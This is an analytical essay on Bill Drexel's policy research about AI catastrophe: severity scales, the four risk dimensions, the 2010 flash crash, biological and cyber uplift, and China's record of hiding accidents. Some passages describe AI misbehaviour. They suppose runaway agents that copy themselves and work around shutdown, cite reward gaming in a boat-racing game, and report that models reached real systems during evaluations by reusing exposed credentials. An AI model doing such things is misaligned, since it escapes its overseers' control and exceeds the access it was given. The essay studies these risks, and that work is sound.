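# Bill Drexel on AI, authoritarian states and the risk of catastrophe

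## Who Bill Drexel is and what he counts as an AI catastrophe

Bill Drexel is an American policy researcher who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), US-China competition and US-India relations. He worked on technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. He argues that AI could help cause national catastrophes far short of human extinction, that China is an especially likely place for one to begin, and that the United States should try to outcompete China because cooperation will yield little.

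Before he wrote about AI accidents, Drexel spent a year in China studying state surveillance. In the autumn of 2018 he visited Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghur people. *Kashgar Coerced* (Drexel, 2020) describes the old Uyghur city of Kashgar as a "smart city" that the Chinese state had built for ethnic repression. Drexel acknowledged that he spoke neither Uyghur nor Chinese and relied on a translator, and that he could not interview people more systematically because of the risk to them.

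His main works on these subjects are:

- *Kashgar Coerced*, June 2020, for the Uyghur Human Rights Project
- *Generative AI Could Be an Authoritarian Breakthrough in Brainwashing*, an op-ed of 2023, with Caleb Withers
- *China Is Flirting with AI Catastrophe*, *Foreign Affairs*, May 2023, with Hannah Kelley
- *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI*, 2023, with Michael Depp
- *Catalyzing Crisis*, CNAS, June 2024, with Caleb Withers
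- *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy*, written after the 2024 election, with Ruby Scanlon
- *Promethean Rivalry*, CNAS, April 2025
- *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, *AI Frontiers*, June 2026

*Catalyzing Crisis*, which sets out Drexel's view of catastrophe most fully, came out of a CNAS project called AI Safety and Stability. CNAS (2022) launched the project that August to study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures, how the Defense Department could make sure its AI is safe and secure, and how governments might steer AI through the specialized chips it runs on. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI, funded the project. Good Ventures (2022), the foundation that pays out many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $5,149,398 to CNAS over three years, and it later added $8,324,325 over another three. In their acknowledgments,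 Drexel and Withers thank Open Philanthropy for making the 2024 report possible. The project is now called AI Security and Stability, and Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving.

Drexel and Withers wrote close to the opposite of the report about extinction that a reader might expect given that funder. CNAS also asserts its editorial independence from donors in its publications, including Egan, Michaels and Withers's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025).

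### The severity scale

Drexel and Withers thought that people arguing about AI in 2024 were using "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. They proposed sorting crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency prompts a local response and a disaster a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, has effects that are "initially unmanageable or mismanaged", and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

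Disaster researchers made similar distinctions long before anyone applied them to AI. The Social Science Research Council's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay on the lessons of Hurricane Katrina, lists at least six differences between the two, including the extent of physical damage. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, so people could not move in with nearby relatives, as they usually do after a disaster. By contrast, Mexico City lost less than two percent of its housing in the 1985 earthquake, which was a major disaster. A speaker in Columbia Public Health's *WTHC Season 2 Episode 4 Transcript* distinguishes events by whose capacity they exceed. A house fire is an emergency because a standing procedure deals with it, a tornado that forces a county to call in the state is a disaster, and an event in which the outside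 help also fails is a catastrophe.

For the disaster researchers, a catastrophe breaks the systems that would normally respond. Drexel and Withers use a broader definition, "unmanageable *or* mismanaged", which also includes events that a state could have handled but didn't.

### Why they separate catastrophic from existential risk

Their first reason is that catastrophic risks are less speculative. They point to past incidents in finance, cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear command as hints of what an AI catastrophe might look like. They also believe that the capabilities needed for a catastrophe are closer to development than those needed for an existential event. Many of the catastrophes they consider are variants of threats the US government already worries about, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial meltdown. CNAS (2024) added in its announcement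 of the report that catastrophic risks are more likely than existential ones.

Drexel and Withers saw catastrophic risk as falling between two more prominent debates, about bias and discrimination in systems already in use and about extinction. They also had a political purpose, which was to get national security officials to take the danger seriously without slowing American AI down. They argued that a country that understands the large risks can build with more confidence and can avoid the sort of accident that turns the public against the technology.

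It is easy to accept that catastrophes are likelier than extinction, but that alone doesn't show they deserve more attention. If one event had a ten percent chance of killing 100,000 people and another had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives from the first and eight million from the second. These figures are invented, and someone who distrusts tiny probabilities may refuse to do the calculation at all.

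The point about timing was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Drexel and Withers could write then that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, did not yet change catastrophic risk much in any single domain. CNAS now describes the best systems as on the verge of surpassing human experts in mathematics, coding and science, which understates their ability in mathematics. Both kinds of risk are closer than they were, and it is no longer clear how many years separate them.

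Washington had not separated catastrophic from existential risk as Drexel and Withers wanted. When the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked for an assessment of the gravest threats over the next 30 years, RAND (2024) covered both kinds of risk together, listing AI with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Officials do have more practice with bank runs than with a hostile superintelligence, so they can act on bank runs sooner. That is a fair reason to start there, but it doesn't show which danger is greater.

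Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, share Drexel and Withers's impatience with talk of extinction. But they also object to the idea of an arms race, which Drexel and Withers accept. They argue that speculation about existential risk and an unsubstantiated story about an arms race together serve to excuse the hasty rollout of military AI.

### One blackout in two countries

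A hypothetical case shows how the scale works. Two countries, each with twenty million people, run their electricity grids with the same AI software. One winter night, one faulty update cuts the power to half of each country.

In the first country, engineers still practice running the grid by hand. Hospitals have fuel for their generators, regional authorities open heated shelters, and power returns within twelve hours. Twenty people die, but the event counts as a disaster rather than a catastrophe because regional government copes with it.

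The second country's power company let its manual operators go years ago. Local officials, afraid of blame, report only a minor fault. Officials in the capital learn the truth on the third day, by which time the water pumps have stopped and the hospital generators have run out of fuel. The army takes over, and 4,000 people die before the power returns. This event was a catastrophe because it needed the highest level of response, officials mismanaged it at the start, and the losses were large. The software, the fault and the number of people who lost power were the same as in the first country.

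This is a sensible way for a government to sort crises. Officials can see who has to act, and they can compare a market crash with an epidemic without first agreeing on how many dollars equal a life. Preparation can also move an event they can't prevent down the scale, so Drexel and Withers recommend that the United States plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad and strengthen its own resilience. The scale also accounts for a danger that a tally of the initial damage would miss. Drexel and Withers warn that AI can weaken a state's ability to cope by degrading the information its public relies on. If fake evacuation orders spread widely during the first country's blackout, the disaster might become a catastrophe even if the fault in the grid were the same.

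Counting only uncontained failures as catastrophes makes the argument partly circular. Suppose two countries each have ten serious AI failures over some period, and the first contains nine of them while the second contains six. The second country has then had four catastrophes to the first country's one, which makes it four times as prone to AI catastrophe but doesn't show that its AI is more dangerous. Drexel and Withers go on to single out China, partly for its record of mismanaging crises. To the extent that their claim about China rests on that record, some of it follows from the definition.

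How well a state manages a shock only partly determines whether it becomes a catastrophe. The losses must also be large, so a bungled response to a small failure doesn't count. And some shocks would overwhelm any state. If an engineered virus killed 100,000 people in a well-run state, that would be a catastrophe however well the state responded.

Authoritarian states are not the only ones that end up on this rung. The United States did in 2005, with Hurricane Katrina. Summarizing the disaster researcher Henry Quarantelli, George Washington University (2005) described a catastrophe like Katrina as one in which local officials cannot function and neighboring communities and states cannot send help. According to testimony before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the state of preparation in mid-August 2005 was such that no leader could have produced a high-performing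 response, and perhaps not even an adequate one. Katrina was close to unmanageable by the week of the storm, but years of decisions not to prepare had made it so.

An alternative is to measure the harm without reference to the state. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper about China's emergency planning, defines catastrophes as exceptionally destructive events that persistently affect many people over a wide area. The threshold is deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster, which could mean as few as dozens killed. By this definition, 4,000 deaths count the same in a small country as in a huge one, whereas on the CNAS scale they might be a catastrophe for Iceland and a disaster for India. But the circularity remains, because the death toll still includes people who died as a result of the response, as most of the 4,000 in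 the second country did. To find out whether one country's AI is more dangerous than another's, a researcher would have to look at how often and how badly the systems fail, before anybody responds.

The scale also has no level for harm that a government intends. In their 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Drexel and Kelley wrote that Beijing's use of AI in its crimes against the Uyghurs "already amounts to a catastrophe". That does not seem to fit the 2024 definition, because the Chinese state organized the repression in Xinjiang rather than failing to manage it. Drexel's two main concerns about AI and authoritarian states, accidents and oppression, therefore need separate arguments, even where he calls both catastrophes.

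### Where loss of control belongs

Catastrophic and existential risk are hardest to separate in the case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Drexel and Withers list loss of control among the technical failures in their four "dimensions" of AI safety, as something that could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Promethean Rivalry* Drexel again put it under catastrophic risk, comparing runaway AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spiraled out of control and eventually hit Russia itself. He described existential risk as a concern about "theoretical future AI systems" more intelligent than humanity.

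NotPetya is a comforting comparison because it was a fixed piece of code. Once defenders had closed the holes it used, it could not look for new ones, but an AI agent might. If a system copies itself, gathers resources and works around each attempt to shut it down, one state's failure to stop it could be the first stage of every state's failure. The definition of a catastrophe describes the effects as *initially* unmanageable, which implies that somebody regains control later. Officials in the first week of such a crisis would have no way of knowing whether they faced a catastrophe or the start of an existential disaster.

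The overlap may extend well beyond loss of control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, assumes that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, by 2070, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 12 percent. Loss of control accounts for about six points, and the other six come from different routes, including existential risks that AI makes worse. These estimates come from a scenario model and are only as reliable as the judgments behind it. If they are even roughly right, about half of the existential risk from AGI doesn't involve loss of control, and some of it could come from the kinds of danger, such as biological weapons, that Drexel and Withers count as catastrophic.

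They could reply that their scale sorts outcomes, not causes, so distinguishing catastrophe from extinction is useful even if both can start the same way. They could add that an AI system would need far greater abilities to defeat every state than to surprise one, and that the evidence for those abilities was thinner when they wrote. Their best answer is probably that testing models for dangerous capabilities, which they recommend, should help against both catastrophe and extinction.

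That seems right for a failure that is visible and slow enough for a state to learn from, but much less convincing for one that moves quickly or stays hidden until it is too late to reverse. Resilience greatly helps the first country in the blackout because it lets the country recover, but recovery is impossible after an existential event. CNAS now lists loss of control over AI agents alongside cyber, biological and nuclear dangers in its project's work on advanced AI.

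## How an AI failure could grow into a catastrophe

In *Catalyzing Crisis*, their CNAS report, Drexel and Withers sort earlier research on AI safety into four dimensions: what AI makes newly possible, how it fails technically, what happens when people build it into complicated systems, and the conditions under which companies and countries develop it. They list 22 issues across the four but do not try to predict which AI catastrophe will come first. They think these issues are most likely to lead to a catastrophe when several occur together.

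### The four dimensions

Drexel and Withers's "new capabilities" category covers the dangers that arise from what AI can now do in different fields. Some of these capabilities are obviously dangerous. In 2022 researchers reported that MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering drugs, had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in a few hours. A CNAS commentary, *To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller* (2023), argued that such tools were escaping regulation while politicians debated more distant risks.

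Other abilities are harder to predict. Emergent capabilities appear as developers build larger models, although nobody set out to create them. Researchers disagree about how sudden they are. Steady progress on each step of a job can look like a leap on the whole job. If a job has ten steps and a model must get them all right, a model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time finishes the job about 11 percent of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time finishes it about 60 percent of the time. Either way, last year's test result is a poor guide to this year's model, so the dispute matters less to a government than it might seem. Latent capabilities, which a model already has but nobody has found, cause a similar problem for anyone testing a model before its release.

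The second dimension is technical safety, which concerns how failures inside an AI system can escalate risks. One issue is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective but defeats its purpose. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it steered in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *AI Accidents*, a brief from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes specification failures and two other kinds. In a robustness failure, a system that works in familiar conditions breaks down in unfamiliar ones. In an assurance failure, the operators can't properly monitor or control the system while it runs.

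Assurance failures are the type of AI failure closest to loss of control, and they now happen in practice. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

Integration, the longest of the four lists, covers how adding AI to a high-risk system can disrupt or derail it. Many of the problems Drexel and Withers describe there involve the people working alongside the machine. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias as relying too much on machines and inappropriately handing judgment over to them. The lumberjack effect is named for the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Automating more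 of a job improves routine performance, but makes human operators perform worse when the machine fails.

Automation bias and the lumberjack effect call for different remedies. Operators with automation bias accept wrong answers from a machine that is still running, so they need practice in doubting it. The lumberjack effect leaves operators unable to take over when the machine stops, and the remedy is practice in working without it. This was the problem in the second country in the blackout example, where the power company had let its manual operators go.

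In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect one another so fast that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* applies the idea to AI. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace a professor without much else going wrong. Language models were complex too, but they had few connections to other systems until OpenAI let ChatGPT use outside software. The essay recommends breaking an AI's work into small pieces and making it ask a person for permission along the way. That should help, though much of the benefit would be lost if automation bias led the person to approve every request without reading it.

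The NotPetya cyberattack shows how far a failure can spread through tightly coupled systems, even without AI. The attackers targeted Ukraine, but the code spread through shared networks to companies around the world and did billions of dollars in damage.

Real cases support this part of the framework. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on more than 200 of them and identifies six ways AI causes harm, including faulty integration and failures of human oversight. These cases do not prove that the same mechanisms would produce a catastrophe, since the harms in a database of ordinary incidents are mostly far smaller.

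The last dimension, conditions of development, covers how the circumstances in which people build AI affect its safety. The main issue is competitive pressure. A company that spends three extra months testing bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals and the public share the benefit of avoiding an accident. Drexel and Withers include competition between countries as well as companies, which is awkward for them because they also want the United States to stay ahead of China. They also include weak safety cultures, too little investment in technical safety research, and the resilience of the society that has to absorb a failure.

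### The flash crash of 2010

The US stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 is a good test of the claim about combinations because two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it almost second by second. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' findings at length in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 that afternoon, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report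 as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

By 2:45 buy orders in the futures market had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual stocks. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds, as IT Brew recounts in *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

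All four dimensions were present. The new capability was trading faster than any person could follow. The technical fault was a badly specified goal. The program's instructions set a target for volume but no limit on price. This wasn't specification gaming, because the program wasn't searching for a loophole. For every 1,000 contracts that the fast traders passed among themselves, the volume target let the program sell about 90 more, so the panic sped up the selling.

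Because the markets were tightly coupled, the fall then spread from one to the next. Traders who profit from price gaps bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, and falling share prices triggered customers' standing orders to sell. The conditions of development included a race among firms for speed, which was unlikely to make markets more stable, according to *Crashes and high frequency trading*, a study for the UK government. No one in the futures market had a duty to keep buying, either. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who usually acted as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

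They also found that the high-speed firms did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The program, too, was following its instructions. This is good evidence for Drexel and Withers's view that the danger lies in combinations, because an inspector who examined each part separately might have approved every one.

The case is a limited model for AI because the selling program followed a simple rule and learned nothing. The crash also wasn't a catastrophe. About $1 trillion of market value vanished in under half an hour, according to Min and Borch's *Systemic failures and organizational risk*, but the market closed only 3 percent down, and regulators later introduced new "circuit breakers" to halt runaway falls. A five-second pause was enough to turn the futures market around because a price can go back up. A pause can't repair a burned-out power station or call back a missile in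 flight, so the same sort of chain would be much more dangerous in those systems.

### The framework applied to biology

Drexel and Withers applied the four dimensions to biology two months later, in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). Their most pressing concern was that general-purpose models might soon help terrorists or lone attackers obtain biological agents, especially by helping them work out why an experiment had failed. They also considered whether states might tailor biological weapons to particular genetic groups or places, a possibility they called speculative.

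The other dimensions add less dramatic routes to catastrophe. A model's safeguards might fail and let it pass on hazardous information, or a model might steer well-meaning researchers toward a medicine with unexpected harmful effects. Automated laboratories could suffer the familiar problems of automation and make it easier for nonspecialists to produce biological agents. Competition could also lead companies and countries to put speed ahead of safety, a danger that Drexel and his coauthor thought was particularly acute in China.

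Still, they judged AI's effect on biological risk so far to be "marginal". They recommended watching how well models give experimental instructions and how far automated and remote laboratories reduce the need for expertise. They also recommended tracking research on genetic susceptibility to disease and on the precise engineering of viruses, since both have medical and military uses. They wanted stronger screening of orders for synthetic genes, regular tests of models' biological abilities and more flexible biodefenses. They were open to licensing a few specialized design tools in the long term.

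### Whether the 2024 judgment still holds

Both reports rest on the judgment that AI had not yet changed catastrophic risk much. For biology, the best direct test since then is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that modeled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

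Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the people with AI tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

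This result supports the 2024 judgment for mid-2025 models and novices working alone, but not much beyond that. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference in completion. A determined attacker might also have a trained colleague or more than eight weeks. The models tested are now well over a year old.

Anthropic's assessments of newer models are less reassuring. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with existing weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A company can treat a threshold as reached out of caution, so the September decision doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker.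 But it does mean that a leading developer no longer relies on the help being marginal.

The change in cybersecurity is clearer. On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Officials had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as AI was finding them, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining hacking software originally built to test defenses with cheap models that anyone can download or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

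On December 1 the agency followed this with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, as KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The NCSC also stressed that the weaknesses under attack were old and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. This is only partly reassuring, because the CNAS scale judges severity by whether a state can cope, and a country that can handle fifty ordinary breaches in a month may not be able to handle five thousand. I would no longer extend the 2024 judgment to cybersecurity, even though these attacks have not caused a catastrophe.

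### A list without weights

Twenty-two issues make 231 possible pairs, and Drexel and Withers don't give probabilities or say which combinations are worst. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeler at the AI Security Institute, holds that no disaster has a single root cause. If so, every technology's faults are most dangerous in combination, and an official with a limited budget still needs to know which to address first.

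Drexel and Withers reply that the most likely catastrophes are hard to predict because they depend on how people bring AI into fields where a failure could disrupt society. In the biology study, they call it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when the risks will develop.

Expert estimates give them some support. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). At 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10 percent if they overlapped completely. Governments can't learn much from such figures until somebody works out how the risks are connected.

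Analysts can rank dangers without forecasting them, as Drexel and Withers did when they picked out four biological capabilities to watch. They could have done the same for finance or the power grid. Analysts can also trace particular routes from a hazard to the eventual harm, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does. This at least shows where a safeguard could prevent the harm.

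Leaving the weights blank also creates a political problem, because somebody will still decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push for military AI hands such decisions to technologists instead of governments and legislatures. Anthropic's biology thresholds are a civilian example, because the company wrote them and judges whether its own models have crossed them.

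### Testing and resilience

Drexel and Withers recommended that policymakers support better testing of what general-purpose models can do. They also wanted federal agencies to build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI by studying the risks of using AI in high-risk fields. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but government testing continued and is now concentrated in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Egan and colleagues wanted Congress and the administration to fund the center properly and put it in charge of AI risk across the government. In November 2025 they warned that companies' voluntary sharing of information would probably be insufficient, and asked for a plan to make testing compulsory if it was.

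The government has since taken up the recommendation on testing, at least in part, through Executive Order 14409, which tasks federal agencies with benchmarking advanced models. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would bring in federally funded research centers as assessors, because they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge.

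Drexel and Withers also called for resilience, but progress on that is harder to find. Seventeen months after their report, Egan and colleagues were still recommending basic preparations: regular exercises with AI companies, a role for those companies in the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents, and a way to learn from them afterward. Testing American models would do little about a failure in a Chinese one, the case that worries Drexel most.

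## Why Drexel expects an AI catastrophe to begin in China

Drexel made his case about China in May 2023, a year before *Catalyzing Crisis*, in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with his CNAS colleague Hannah Kelley. The article opens with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War was a 1986 accident at an obscure power station in Soviet Ukraine, not the nuclear exchange people had feared. A flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused it, and the authorities bungled the response. Estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

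Drexel and Kelley think AI could follow the same pattern, and that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China." They argue that the Chinese state suppresses news of accidents, so the public stays optimistic about technology and careless companies face few consequences for their mistakes. They add that a government trying to overtake a rival accepts risks that the rival would not. When something goes wrong, officials hide it to protect their careers, which lets a small failure grow into a large one.

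Censorship, optimism and ambition would make accidents more likely, while cover-ups would make them worse. Evidence of cover-ups therefore can't show that Chinese AI fails more often.

### Disaster amnesia

Drexel and Kelley use the term "disaster amnesia" for a public's failure to learn from accidents because the state suppresses news of them. They argue that in the United States, an accident leads to news coverage, public anger and then new rules. Their example is Ohio, where legislators were working on rail safety after a train derailed in February 2023 and released toxic chemicals into the air over East Palestine.

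In China, by contrast, censors keep most such accidents out of the news and officials falsify death tolls. They think even the scandals that became public changed little, and cite toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. Each time the government punished scapegoats and announced reforms, and after the Wenzhou crash the authorities buried the wreckage.

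They also cite nearly 200,000 premature deaths from China's nuclear tests, which the state has never acknowledged. That figure seems to come from a physicist's model rather than a count. This part of the argument is hard to prove or disprove, because a state that hides its disasters also hides the data needed to measure them.

Chinese aviation is a partial counterexample. China's airlines had a string of fatal crashes in the 1990s and early 2000s, then improved enough to go from 2010 to 2022 without a major one. So censorship of the public doesn't stop engineers and regulators from learning, at least in an industry with foreign standards and passengers. But three years after a China Eastern crash killed 132 people in 2022, investigators had not published a full report. The contrast also slightly overstates how readily the United States learns from accidents. Senators introduced a rail safety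 bill after the East Palestine derailment, but it never reached a floor vote in that Congress.

### What the optimism surveys measure

Drexel and Kelley take their figures on optimism from a survey that the polling company Ipsos published in 2022. In it, 35 percent of Americans and nearly four in five Chinese said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, which Drexel and Kelley describe as AI having more benefits than risks. The gap remained in Ipsos's 2024 survey, when the figures were 39 percent and 83 percent. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole.

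Public enthusiasm for AI products doesn't necessarily mean that engineers ignore safety warnings. Safety culture depends on whether people inside an organization report hazards and whether anyone acts on the reports, and a public poll about products measures neither. Drexel and Kelley mention surveys suggesting that engineers at American AI labs worry more about safety than the public does. Their argument needs a comparison with Chinese engineers, but they give no equivalent evidence for them.

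Kelley accepted part of this in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. She said optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that the real concern is its causes: a loose safety culture, a reckless drive to go where Americans won't, and a history of mismanaged and forgotten crises. But the article itself also mentions a more innocent explanation. China grew rich while adopting new technology very quickly, so people there have good reason to associate the two.

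Drexel told Webster that America was in its *Black Mirror* phase with technology and China still in its *Star Trek* phase. Kelley didn't expect China to leave that phase soon, because its media carried no lessons from past failures. The mood in China has since darkened, though over jobs rather than accidents. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that fears of losing work to AI have risen sharply over the past two years among ordinary people and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he adds that the Communist Party is now concerned about this anxiety itself. These fears show that censorship hasn't kept the Chinese public uniformly cheerful about AI.

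### A challenger in a hurry

Theorists have long warned that rivals in AI might each neglect safety to keep up with the other. Drexel and Kelley add that an ambitious challenger tends to accept more danger than an established leader. China aims to become the world's premier center of AI innovation by 2030. The technology executive Kai-Fu Lee has praised its government's tolerance for risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians."

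Drexel and Kelley's historical cases vary in quality. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to force the pace of farming and steelmaking, led to a famine in which an estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. It shows how much damage a hurried autocracy can do, but Mao imposed it on the whole country by decree, so it is very different from an engineering accident. The rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996, during a rush into the commercial launch business, is a closer match. The case of He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, is weaker because he did the work in secret and later went to prison for it, although Drexel and Kelley point out that he received praise in China until foreigners objected.

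Later research gives the challenger theory some support. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China judges its technology and economy. Beijing's appetite for risk therefore seems to depend on its relative position. But that appetite can change, and China might regulate AI more tightly if it felt secure in the technology.

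Some Chinese developers do sound hurried. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements on advanced AI. But American companies also have reasons to hurry, with Chinese competitors close behind them, and Drexel and Kelley don't show that those companies are taking fewer risks.

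### Officials who hide bad news

Drexel and Kelley's best evidence is that officials suppress early warnings after an accident, just when a warning would help most. An official may lose his job at once for reporting a problem but may get away with hiding it. In the famine under Mao, officials concealed the first signs of a bad harvest, and people starved as a result.

According to Drexel and Kelley, at least one million Chinese people contracted HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Official Chinese estimates are far lower, and the true number may never be known. Local officials suppressed evidence for years, and many were promoted even after the effects were known.

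SARS and COVID-19 make a better test because they are two outbreaks of similar diseases in the same country, with an attempt at reform in between. SARS began in 2002, and the government covered it up for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. China then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. Even so, after the first recorded COVID-19 case in Wuhan in December 2019, the government took weeks to acknowledge that the virus spread between people. By the time it did, on January 20, 2020, some seven million people had left Wuhan, according to Drexel and Kelley. Despite the reforms, the authorities still harassed and detained doctors and journalists who spoke out.

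How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of failure. If an AI system blacks out a city, people notice immediately, and a cover-up can only delay help or hide the cause. An AI agent that has copied itself outside a company's servers is much easier to conceal. The engineers who discover it would face the same choice as the doctors in Wuhan, and Kelley said whistleblowers have essentially no protection.

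### Democratic failures and the wider record

Drexel and Kelley chose these cases, and all of them are failures. A writer arguing the opposite could fill an article with disasters in democracies. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Britain also had a contaminated-blood scandal, in which more than 30,000 patients contracted HIV or hepatitis from transfusions and blood products, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and about 3,000 died. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had hidden much of the truth for decades, which is close to how Drexel and Kelley would expect an authoritarian government to behave. But British voters, newspapers and courts did eventually force the inquiry and compensation, which Chinese victims have not had.

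Studies of many countries are a fairer test than a list of scandals. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that fewer people died in democracies. This supports Drexel and Kelley, though fewer people also died in richer countries. In *Gimme Shelter* (2017), Persson and Povitkina found that democracy helps only where institutions work well. Where institutions are poor, more people seem to suffer in democracies than in authoritarian states.

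On average, democracies do have an advantage, but it depends on more conditions than the article suggests when it claims that authoritarian states are "far more prone" to missteps that worsen an accident. These studies also count deaths from natural disasters such as storms, floods and earthquakes, so they offer some evidence about how governments prepare and respond but none about whether an authoritarian country's engineers make more mistakes.

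### Regulation and the lag behind America

One objection Drexel and Kelley anticipated was that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does. They replied that much of Beijing's AI legislation aims only to keep companies obedient to the government and competitive with Western ones, and to suppress information that threatens the regime.

This was a fair reply in 2023. Six weeks after the article, Sheehan (2023) judged in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Beijing was leading the way in regulating AI. But China's first AI rules concerned recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They required companies to carry out safety evaluations, though a model could pass these and still help someone make a nerve agent. As Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, the evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive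 or infringed people's economic and social rights.

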